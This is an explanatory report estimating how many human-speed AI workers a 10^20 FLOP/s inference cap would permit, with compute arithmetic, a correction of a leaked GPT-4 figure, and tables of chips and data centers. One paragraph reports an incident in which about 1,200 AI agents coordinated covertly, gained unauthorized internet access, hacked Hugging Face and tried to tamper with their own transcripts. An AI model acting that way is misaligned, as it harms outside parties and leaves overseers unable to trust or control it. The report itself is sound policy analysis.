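# How Many Human-Speed AI Workers an Inference Compute Limit Allows

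## What an inference rate cap limits, and what counts as a human-speed worker

An inference rate cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. The speed is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) called for such a cap, and a 2025 revision of the essay put it at 10^20 FLOP/s, or a hundred billion billion operations per second. A more familiar measure is the number of people whose thinking or work the permitted computation could match.

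### Tokens, parameters and operations

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

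Training sets a model's parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns input into output. Inference is running the trained model to produce text in response to input. The model generates one token at a time, and each token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only these active parameters count toward the compute per token. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing, uses this rule of two FLOP per active parameter in its 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. By this rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token.

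Notation and numerical precision can both mislead a newcomer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) uses FLOP for an amount of computation and FLOPS for a speed, while other authors write FLOPs as a plural. Precision matters because a chip performs more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits. Aguirre notes that performance can differ by a factor of ten depending on precision and chip design, and therefore standardizes on 16-bit numbers. A cap without a stated precision would be loose by up to the same factor.

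### A limit on speed compared with a limit on training

Most rules now in force are based on total compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. Training compute stands in for capability because the two have tended to rise together and a developer can estimate compute before training begins.

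A cap on total compute limits how many operations a system can perform, and a rate cap limits how fast it can perform them. A developer with slow machines can reach any total by waiting, whereas a rate cap applies at every moment and is never used up. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^27 operations, the ceiling Aguirre proposes for training, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A rate cap on its own would let the system continue at the same speed after that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats both as legitimate ways to write a threshold, but rate limits are less common. Of the eight proposals for international agreements it compares, four name thresholds, and only two of those include a strict limit in FLOP/s.

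The case for adding a rate limit is that a threshold on training compute doesn't account for how many copies of a model are run or how long each computes before answering. Once a model is trained, the chips that trained it are free to run a great many copies of it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and calls the number of copies a key parameter for governance because it affects how large an impact a new model has on the day it is ready. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. On one estimate that Ord reports, ten times more inference compute on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, although the gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude.

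Aguirre defines the capped rate as the computation that goes into a system's next output, divided by the time between that output and the one before. It covers every calculation that could have changed the output, including the work of other AI models whose results fed into it. Read literally, this definition puts two copies of a model serving unrelated customers under the cap separately, because neither affects the other's answers, while agents that exchange messages count together. The cap would then limit the size of a connected group, but not the total amount of AI that a company or country runs. For a single model running steadily, Aguirre also approximates the rate as the speed of the whole computing cluster. This approximation is easier to check, and it is stricter because it counts unrelated copies together if they share the same machines.

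### Why anyone would count people

The main reason to want a headcount is that the workers could act as a connected group. Aguirre argues that once AI reaches expert level, merely running many such systems in parallel and at high speed, with far better communication than people have, would probably amount to a highly superhuman AI. On this view, the group could be dangerous even if no single system in it were exceptional.

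*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of scale, since nobody knows how a thousand times as many agents would have behaved, or whether a tenth as many could have done the same.

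A figure in FLOP/s does not determine how large such a group could be, because the same 10^20 FLOP/s could run one enormous model or millions of small ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that, in general, one compute budget is compatible with anything from a handful of supercomputers to a large number of "pocket AIs". A headcount requires an assumption about which of these is running, but it can be compared with the size of a research laboratory or an army.

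### The headcount formula

The calculation divides the computation available by the computation that one person's worth of thinking or work requires:

**Headcount = (capped rate × utilization) / (FLOP per token × tokens per second per person)**

The numerator is the number of useful operations the system performs each second. The denominator is the FLOP/s per worker, the computing rate needed to sustain one human-equivalent. Both are in operations per second, so the units cancel and the result is a plain number.

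Take a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and a model that uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, slightly above the 7 that Aguirre uses and the roughly 8.4 implied by Epoch AI's 380 words per minute. One AI thinking at that speed needs 2×10^11 × 10 = 2×10^12 FLOP/s. The cap therefore allows 10^20 / (2×10^12) = 50 million such AIs if every permitted operation does useful work, or 5 million if only a tenth do.

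That tenth is the utilization, the fraction of their nominal (theoretical maximum) rate that chips achieve. Chips fall short of the nominal rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference achieves between 5 and 30 percent of it. Whether utilization belongs in the formula depends on what the law measures. If regulators count operations performed, all 10^20 are useful and the answer stays at 50 million workers. If they add up the chips' nominal rates, the answer is 5 million. Aguirre's definition, which refers to the compute used to produce an output, fits the first reading, and the cluster-speed shortcut fits the second.

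The other inputs affect the headcount just as strongly. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a model that uses a tenth as much compute per token raises the headcount tenfold, and errors in several inputs can compound.

A cap that allows fifty million human-speed thinkers could instead be used to run fewer, faster copies. A copy that writes 1,000 tokens per second, a hundred times faster than the person in the example thinks, uses a hundred times the computing rate, so the same cap would cover 500,000 of them. Ord treats the two arrangements as roughly equivalent because they deliver the same number of "human-days-equivalent" of AI work each day. But when each step of the work depends on the last, a few fast copies will finish sooner than many slow ones. The cap does not determine which arrangement an operator gets. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*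 explains that a model must have all its earlier tokens before it can produce the next one, which restricts the speed of a single copy, while FLOP/s capacity mostly determines how many requests the hardware can handle at once. An inference rate cap therefore limits the total amount of AI thinking fairly directly, but only loosely limits how fast any one copy thinks.

### Thinkers and worker-equivalents

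The least settled term in the formula is "tokens per second per person". If it means the speed of human thought, the formula gives the number of human-speed thinkers, which are copies of a model that produce tokens as fast as a person thinks. This number does not depend on the quality of their thinking.

The other reading is based on the number of tokens a model needs to finish what a person would finish. The result is a number of worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the computation needed to do as much in a day as one person does in an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues use this method, dividing the tokens a developer can generate per day by the tokens a model uses on a task that would take a human researcher one workday.

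The readings diverge because a model can need more or fewer tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch AI found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinking at 10 tokens per second would use 36,000 in that time. For translation, the model needs far fewer tokens than human thinking time would suggest. The worker count can therefore be higher or lower than the thinker count, depending on the job, and it applies only to jobs the AI can do at all. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that its median estimate of 7 million digital workers does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

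Working hours need a separate adjustment, because a model can run 24 hours a day and the standard human workday is eight. At 10 tokens per second, a person thinks through 288,000 tokens in a workday, and a model running without a break produces 864,000 in a day. One continuous thinker therefore does three workdays of thinking each day, and 50 million of them do 150 million. (Against a forty-hour week the ratio would be 4.2, but the usual convention compares days.) The factor of three is easy to apply twice by mistake. Both Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues divide a full day's output of tokens by the tokens for an eight-hour human day, so their headcounts already include the factor, while a count of thinkers running at the same moment does not.

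If finishing a person's day of work takes 3 million tokens, a system at the cap can supply about 14 million worker-equivalents, since it produces 4.3×10^13 tokens a day at full utilization. The 3 million figure is within the range that Epoch AI's figures imply and is about ten times what the person would think in that day. The table compares this count with the others, all for 10^20 FLOP/s and 2×10^11 FLOP per token.

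| What the number counts | Tokens assumed | Full utilization | 10 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed thinkers at any moment | 10 per second | 50 million | 5 million |
| Eight-hour days of thought, per day | 288,000 per workday | 150 million | 15 million |
| Worker-equivalents | 3 million per workday | 14 million | 1.4 million |

Comparisons with the human brain divide the cap by an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain or a mind, without counting tokens. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 100,000 workers at full utilization. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* works through an example with 10^18 FLOP for each subjective second of a digital mind, which would reduce the number to 100. The worked example above arrives at 50 million because it uses 2×10^12 FLOP/s per worker,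 500 times less than the lower of these two figures.

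## Where the 10^20 FLOP/s limit comes from

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed 10^20 FLOP/s as a starting value for the cap. The essay is the fourth version of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, which Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, first published in November 2023. The first version equated 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s with the speed at which a person processes text, and the 2024 version used 10^16 as its example cap. The 2025 figure is 10,000 times higher, and Aguirre gives no reason for it in the proposal's list of provisions or technical appendices. The early estimate of human speed is also wrong by a factor of about a thousand, which greatly changes how many human-speed AIs the cap appears to allow.

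### The early drafts: a limit near one human mind

The rate limit in the 2023 draft was meant to keep AI at a pace people could follow. Aguirre reasoned that humans cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do, so the most powerful and general parts of an AI system should not greatly outpace a person. Narrower parts could run as fast as ordinary software.

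In the main text, Aguirre left the legal limit open, writing it as "M petaFLOP/s" alongside a training limit of "N yottaFLOP". A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations and a yottaFLOP is 10^24. A footnote used 10 petaFLOP/s and 10 yottaFLOP as example cutoffs. Aguirre argued for stopping near the level of 2023 as a precaution. Aguirre did not claim to know how far AI could advance before people lost control of it, and argued that the race would become harder to interrupt as systems grew more powerful.

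Aguirre's September 2024 draft set limits in the plan itself of 100 yottaFLOP (10^26 FLOP) for training and 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s) for inference. By Aguirre's estimate of human speed, the inference limit was enough for between one and ten human-speed minds. About thirty RTX 4090s, a high-end gaming card of the time that runs at 330 teraFLOP/s (3.3×10^14 FLOP/s), would reach it. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10 petaFLOP/s would have needed regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing.

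Both drafts applied the limit to inference on "a given neural network", so it largely did not cover groups of networks. Aguirre acknowledged that enough well-made networks, correctly connected, might add up to a superhuman general AI even if each stayed under the limit. Aguirre expected such a composite to be easier to manage than one giant network, but only if its designers deliberately made it possible to interpret and monitor.

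### The error in the human-speed estimate

The range of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s is based on a footnote about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The footnote uses three figures: 128 A100s (Nvidia data center chips) to run the model, 560 teraFLOP to produce each token, and 7 tokens per second as the human pace. Multiplying the last two gives 3.9×10^15 FLOP/s, which is within the range.

The figure of 560 teraFLOP per token cannot be right. At two operations per active parameter, it would require a model with 280 trillion active parameters. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters in total, and only some of those are active for any one token.

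The error probably comes from a widely circulated leak. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported that each token uses about 280 billion parameters and "~560 TFLOPs". At two operations per parameter, 280 billion parameters require 560 billion operations, or 0.56 teraFLOP. They repeat the mistake in the same passage, writing that a version of GPT-4 that used all 1.8 trillion parameters would need 3,700 teraFLOP per token, when the correct figure is about 3.7. Elsewhere in the article, they state the rule of two operations per parameter correctly, so the mistake is in the units.

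Other numbers in the leak support the figure of 280 billion. GPT-4 reportedly sends each token through two "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion shared parameters, for a total of 277 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per training token, so 280 billion active parameters and the reported 13 trillion tokens imply 2.2×10^25 FLOP, close to the 2.15×10^25 that Patel and Wong report. A model with 280 trillion active parameters would have needed a thousand times as much compute.

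The 128 chips may have made the mistake harder to notice. An A100 has a nominal rate of 312 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so 128 of them have a nominal rate of about 4×10^16 FLOP/s. A single user who needed 3.9×10^15 FLOP/s would use a tenth of that, a believable utilization for inference. But according to Patel and Wong, OpenAI regularly processed more than 4,000 requests together on its inference clusters. At 7 tokens per second each and 560 gigaFLOP per token, 4,000 requests need about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, or 40 percent of the nominal rate, which is high for inference but physically possible. At 560 teraFLOP per token, the same requests would need about 400 times more computation than the chips could deliver.

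OpenAI did not confirm these details, and the leaks do not fully agree. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) also describes an earlier rumor of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. If two of those were active for each token, the compute per token would be about 60 percent higher than on the figures above, which is a small difference compared with a factor of a thousand.

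The table shows what the correction does to the headcount, assuming that every permitted operation does useful work.

| Basis for the estimate | FLOP/s per human-speed thinker | Headcount at 10^16 FLOP/s | Headcount at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the 2023 range | 10^16 | 1 | 10,000 |
| The 2023 footnote as written | 3.9×10^15 | 2 or 3 | 25,500 |
| The footnote with units corrected | 3.9×10^12 | 2,550 | 25.5 million |

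A cap that seemed to allow one human-speed mind in 2024 would thus have allowed about 2,550 copies of GPT-4, each producing text at 7 tokens per second. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the corrected count is about 25 million, half of the 50 million in the earlier worked example. GPT-4 reportedly has nearly three times as many active parameters as the model in that example, which lowers the count, but the slower human pace of 7 tokens per second partly offsets this.

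Someone could still defend 10^15 FLOP/s per mind because it is also a common estimate for the human brain, but the argument in the footnote is about the compute needed to run a language model.

### What the 2025 proposal contains

In the 2025 essay, Aguirre applies the limit to all the inference that an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software" can perform, not just to a single network. In principle, this closes the gap in the earlier drafts. *How to not build AGI*, the website edition of the policy chapter, gives the same numbers.

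The capped rate depends on how far back computation is counted. Aguirre's "compute causal graph" for an output includes the model's data preparation and training as well as its inference. If other AI models supplied some of the input, their computation also counts, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Any earlier computation that could have affected the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it did not.

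All the computation in this graph is the "Output Compute". The rate is how quickly that total grows from one output to the next:

**Inference compute rate = (Output Compute of the new output − Output Compute of the previous output) / time between the two outputs**

For GPT-4 serving one user, the training compute appears in both totals and cancels out. This leaves 5.6×10^11 FLOP for the new token, or 3.9×10^12 FLOP/s at 7 tokens per second. It is an open legal question how much contact makes several agents one system under this definition.

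The companion limit of 10^27 FLOP is ambiguous. In the list of provisions, it applies to "the total compute going into any AI model output", which by Aguirre's definitions includes inference as well as training. In the appendices, it applies only to training. If training used half of the 10^27 FLOP, a system running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the broader limit after about 58 days of continuous work on a single chain of outputs, unless a person stepped in with significant new input. The narrower limit would not restrict how long the system could work.

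Aguirre proposes two thresholds below the cap. Developers would report to a regulator any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. They would submit good-faith estimates every quarter at first, and later attach cryptographically verified totals to each output. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. This threshold for direct oversight is 100 times higher than in the 2024 draft, while the cap increased by a much larger factor.

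The second threshold concerns liability. Aguirre wants developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems to face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were careless. Developers could avoid this by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference. Systems that are narrow, weak or passive, or that have strong safety guarantees, could be exempt even above that threshold.

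| Rate | Consequence in the 2025 proposal | Human-speed thinkers, using GPT-4's corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting and, for clusters, regular permission to compute | 255,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Highest possible ceiling for the compute-based exemption from strict liability | 2.55 million |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition above this rate | 25.5 million |

Even the reporting threshold therefore corresponds to a quarter of a million human-speed thinkers. Aguirre intends the cap mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit, unless it is "quite low", probably won't prevent human-level general AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption.

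Both caps are "adjustable as appropriate". In the 2023 draft, Aguirre noted that better algorithms might make a lower limit necessary, but the only change the plan expressly let the international agency make was to raise it. Since 2024 the proposal has allowed the agency to raise or lower the limit. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concludes that under such a trend a fixed limit would not stay useful for long. If language models improved at the same pace, after five years a system could do with 10^18 FLOP/s what had once taken 10^20.

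### Possible origins of the number

Aguirre briefly justifies the training cap, noting that 10^27 FLOP was more than any existing model had used and that better knowledge of how capability grows with compute might support a different number. He gives no similar justification for the rate cap. He bases both caps on the idea that total computation is an imperfect but measurable proxy for capability, which explains why one might limit compute but not why the rate limit should be 10^20 FLOP/s.

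One plausible explanation is that Aguirre derived the rate cap from the training cap. A cluster running at the rate cap reaches the training cap in just under four months, a realistic length for a large training run. The reporting thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s have the same ratio, and in a footnote Aguirre describes 10^25 FLOP as what a 10^18 FLOP/s cluster would compute in several months. The 2024 limits did not have this relationship, since a cluster running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have taken more than 300 years to reach the training limit of 10^26 FLOP. If this explanation is correct, the rate cap reflects the size of a machine that could train the largest permitted model, not a judgment about how many AI workers would be safe.

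Practicality may also have played a part. The 128 chips that reportedly ran GPT-4 already had a combined rated speed four times the 2024 limit. A regulator who measured compliance by the speed of the cluster would have had to prohibit an ordinary commercial service, even though each user received only a tiny share of the computation.

In another footnote in the 2025 essay, Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would need about 10^20 FLOP/s to match human speed on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but does not link this estimate to the cap. If the cap were based on it, the cap would represent one human-speed puzzle solver, compared with 25.5 million human-speed thinkers in the corrected GPT-4 calculation. The results differ so much partly because the o3 estimate covers all the computation needed to finish a task, while the GPT-4 figure covers only producing tokens at a human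 pace.

### The US reporting threshold and other limits

The same number had already appeared in US policy. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on October 30, 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the federal government. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, a cluster qualified if it was in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The order also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

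The order and Aguirre use the same number in very different ways. The order required disclosure and did not limit what a company could run. It also concerned the nominal capacity of hardware in one building, whereas Aguirre's definition concerns the computation that contributes to an output, wherever it takes place. Two data centers each just below the threshold would not have met the order's cluster criterion, even if they ran one connected group of agents. As Data Center Dynamics noted, the order also left the numerical precision unclear. An H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, has about twice the nominal rate at 8 bits that it has at 16, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on the precision used.

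The order's threshold makes most sense as a way to identify machines that could train the next generation of models. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, whose combined nominal rate is 7.8×10^18 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the threshold. A cluster at the threshold could complete a reportable training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in roughly five weeks at the 32 to 36 percent utilization they give for GPT-4's training. The threshold was not aimed at inference, and a count of AI workers would not have helped to set it.

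Other plans to prevent superintelligence rely less on a rate limit. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as a more centralized proposal that would put all frontier AI development through a single international body and use outright bans instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses that plan too, but expects it to require even more political will.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require countries to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have a nominal rate of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, close to Aguirre's 2024 cap. The cluster threshold is meant to prevent secret training. A hidden cluster just below it would need about two years at full speed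 to reach 10^24 FLOP. The threshold would be a much weaker limit on the number of AI workers, because at GPT-4's corrected compute per token, the same 16 chips could run about 4,000 human-speed thinkers at full utilization.

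## How much hardware 10^20 FLOP/s is

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the combined nominal speed of about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. About 10,000 B200s, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, reach the same speed with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the 4-bit speed of one such rack, the GB200 NVL72, as 720 petaFLOP/s (7.2×10^17 FLOP/s), so the cap would allow about 139 racks.

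### Precision and chip generation

Much of this tenfold difference comes from precision. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so a chip of the same size can do more multiplications at once. Peak speed generally doubles each time the number of bits is halved, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A B200 reaches about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 5×10^15 at 8 bits and 10^16 at 4 bits, a fourfold range. The remaining factor of 2.5 arises because a B200 is faster than an H100 at the same precision. Precision matters even more on Rubin, the newest Nvidia generation on sale in late 2026. Nvidia lists 4×10^15 FLOP/s per chip at 16 bits and 3.5×10^16 at 4 bits, almost nine times as much.

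The table shows how much of each kind of hardware adds up to 10^20 FLOP/s at nominal speed. The B300 is a faster version of the B200.

| Chip | Precision | Chips | Racks of 72 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 101,000 | – | 147 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 50,500 | – | 73 MW |
| B200 | 16-bit | 40,000 | 556 | 84 MW |
| B200 | 8-bit | 20,000 | 278 | 42 MW |
| B200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 139 | 21 MW |
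| B300 | 4-bit | 6,700 | 93 | 15 MW |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 25,000 | 347 | 63 MW |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 5,700 | 79 | 14 MW |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 2,900 | 40 | 7 MW |

The power figures in the H100 and Blackwell rows use the server power per chip from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) (1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a B200), plus 14 percent for other computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add another 20 to 40 percent at peak. The Rubin figures are scaled down from Nvidia's design for a 100 MW site with 40,000 chips, so they may already include some of that overhead.

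Running a model at lower precision raises the headcount because chips do more operations per second at 4 bits than at 16, while the model needs roughly the same number per token. Suppose a regulator rates chips at 16 bits, the standard Aguirre uses, and allows an operator 40,000 B200s. At 4 bits, those chips have a nominal speed of 4×10^20 FLOP/s, and the 50 million human-speed thinkers in the earlier example become 200 million. With 25,000 Rubin chips, the number would be about 440 million. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, since operators often run part of the model at 8 bits even when its weights are stored in 4.

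A regulator could correct for this by multiplying each operation by its bit width, so that a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI mentions this measure, called total processing performance, as an alternative to its own 8-bit counts. A B200 gets the same score at every precision, but Rubin would still score 2.2 times higher at 4 or 8 bits than at 16.

Nvidia's data sheets can introduce another factor of two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", meaning the chip skips some multiplications by zero. These speeds are double what most workloads can use. The table uses "dense" speeds, which assume no skipping. Product names can also create a factor-of-two ambiguity. A GB200 is strictly a module containing two B200s, so a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 GB200s, or 72 B200s. A limit written as "10,000 GB200s" could mean either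 10,000 or 20,000 chips.

Rubin is already shipping in large numbers. The platform generated $20 billion in its first quarter on the market (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). On December 1, 2026, an Nvidia executive announced that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, in Korean). A month's shipment of 1,000 racks has a nominal speed of 2.9×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, enough for about three systems at the cap, or 2.5×10^21 at 4 bits, enough for about 25.

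Park also describes a plan by Nvidia and Foxconn to sell seven Rubin racks preassembled in a container, which could cut installation at a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. Exceeding the cap would take six of these containers at 4 bits and 50 at 16 bits. A cluster this small could be hard to detect. Epoch AI finds large data centers partly by looking for cooling equipment and substations in satellite images, and acknowledges that sites below 100 MW are easier to miss. A system of Rubin chips at the cap would need less than 100 MW at any of the precisions in the table.

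### The largest data centers

Epoch AI reports data center size in H100-equivalents, which it defines by 8-bit speed. One H100-equivalent is 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s, so the cap equals about 50,500 of them. An H100, like most of its competitors, runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so the cap is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. Chips can rank differently by 8-bit speed than by 16-bit speed. A Rubin chip is worth almost nine H100s at 8 bits but only four at 16.

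SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center by both power and computing capacity. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.9×10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is 29 times the cap. At 16 bits, it is about 15 times the cap. In August, the site had roughly 440,000 Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

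OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a nominal speed 20 times the cap at 8 bits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s there on November 1, along with older chips. At 4 bits, the B300s alone are rated at 4.5×10^21 FLOP/s, 45 times the cap. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, uses more power than Abilene but has a fifth less capacity. It was built around Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, about 700,000 Trainium2s provided 470,000 H100-equivalents.

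Power is therefore only a rough guide to whether a site exceeds the cap. At 8 bits, Colossus 2 needs about 43 MW for each 10^20 FLOP/s and New Carlisle needs 64 MW. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, needs 106 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about an 80 percent chance that any one power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With an error of that size, all the American sites mentioned so far would still exceed the cap.

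In early November, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. Its nominal speed was 1.6 times the cap at 8 bits but 0.8 times at 16 bits, so its legal status would depend on the precision written into the law. Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December and bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents, which would put it just above the cap at 16 bits too.

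Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was the first single site to reach the cap at 16-bit precision, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. It had doubled in size by the time Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI.

A site can exceed 10^20 FLOP/s without running any AI system above the cap. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Its operators can divide the chips among many unrelated jobs, and each job could be a separate system under Aguirre's main definition. But Aguirre's cluster-speed shortcut would put the whole site over the limit if its chips formed a single cluster. Epoch AI's definition of a data center doesn't settle whether they do, because it includes nearby buildings even if they don't share a network.

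### Leading developers and the world's chips

The leading developers spread their work over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This is 34 times the cap at 8-bit precision. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, and SpaceXAI had the least of the five developers in the estimate, at 615,000.

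These totals include research and training as well as inference. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, so its inference fleet at the end of the year was probably around 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 17 times the cap at 8 bits. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training that year. If it also used most of its chips for those purposes, fewer than 600,000 of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents were serving users, but that fleet could still have been up to 12 times the cap. The split is less clear for the other three, but even a tenth of SpaceXAI's chips would have exceeded the cap at 8 bits.

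Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install after sale, or 12 million if they take six. At 16-bit precision, 16 million H100-equivalents are enough for about 160 separate systems at the cap.

Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing capacity to roughly triple again in 2026 and OpenAI's to roughly quadruple. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, nearly 140 times the number the cap allows at 8-bit precision.

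The next table gives nominal, dense speeds as multiples of 10^20 FLOP/s. The H100-equivalents are Epoch AI's 8-bit figures, and the 16-bit column assumes each chip runs half as fast at that precision.

| Site or fleet | Date | H100-equivalents | Computing power | Multiple at 8 bits | Multiple at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Sept. 2024 | 100,000 | – | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Colossus 2 | Nov. 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 29 | 15 |
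| Stargate Abilene | Nov. 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 20 | 10 |
| New Carlisle | Nov. 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 16 | 8 |
| Meta Prometheus | Nov. 2026 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 15 | 8 |
| Huawei Horinger | Nov. 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, all uses | Dec. 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,900 MW | 34 | 17 |
| OpenAI, inference only | Dec. 2025 | about 870,000 | – | 17 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind, all uses | Dec. 2025 | 1,583,000 | – | 31 | 16 |
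| Anthropic, all uses | Dec. 2025 | 1,190,000 | 1,400 MW | 24 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, all uses | Dec. 2025 | 996,000 | – | 20 | 10 |
| SpaceXAI, all uses | Dec. 2025 | 615,000 | – | 12 | 6 |
| World, operating | Dec. 2025 | about 16 million | – | 317 | 158 |
| World, sold | Dec. 2025 | about 20 million | – | 396 | 198 |

Blackwell chips alone have a higher total speed at 4 bits than all the world's chips have at 8 bits. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks, which hold B300s. Together these racks have a nominal 4-bit speed of 4.2×10^22 FLOP/s, or about 420 times the cap, although they made up about 40 percent of the world's supply.

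### OpenAI's inference service in autumn 2025

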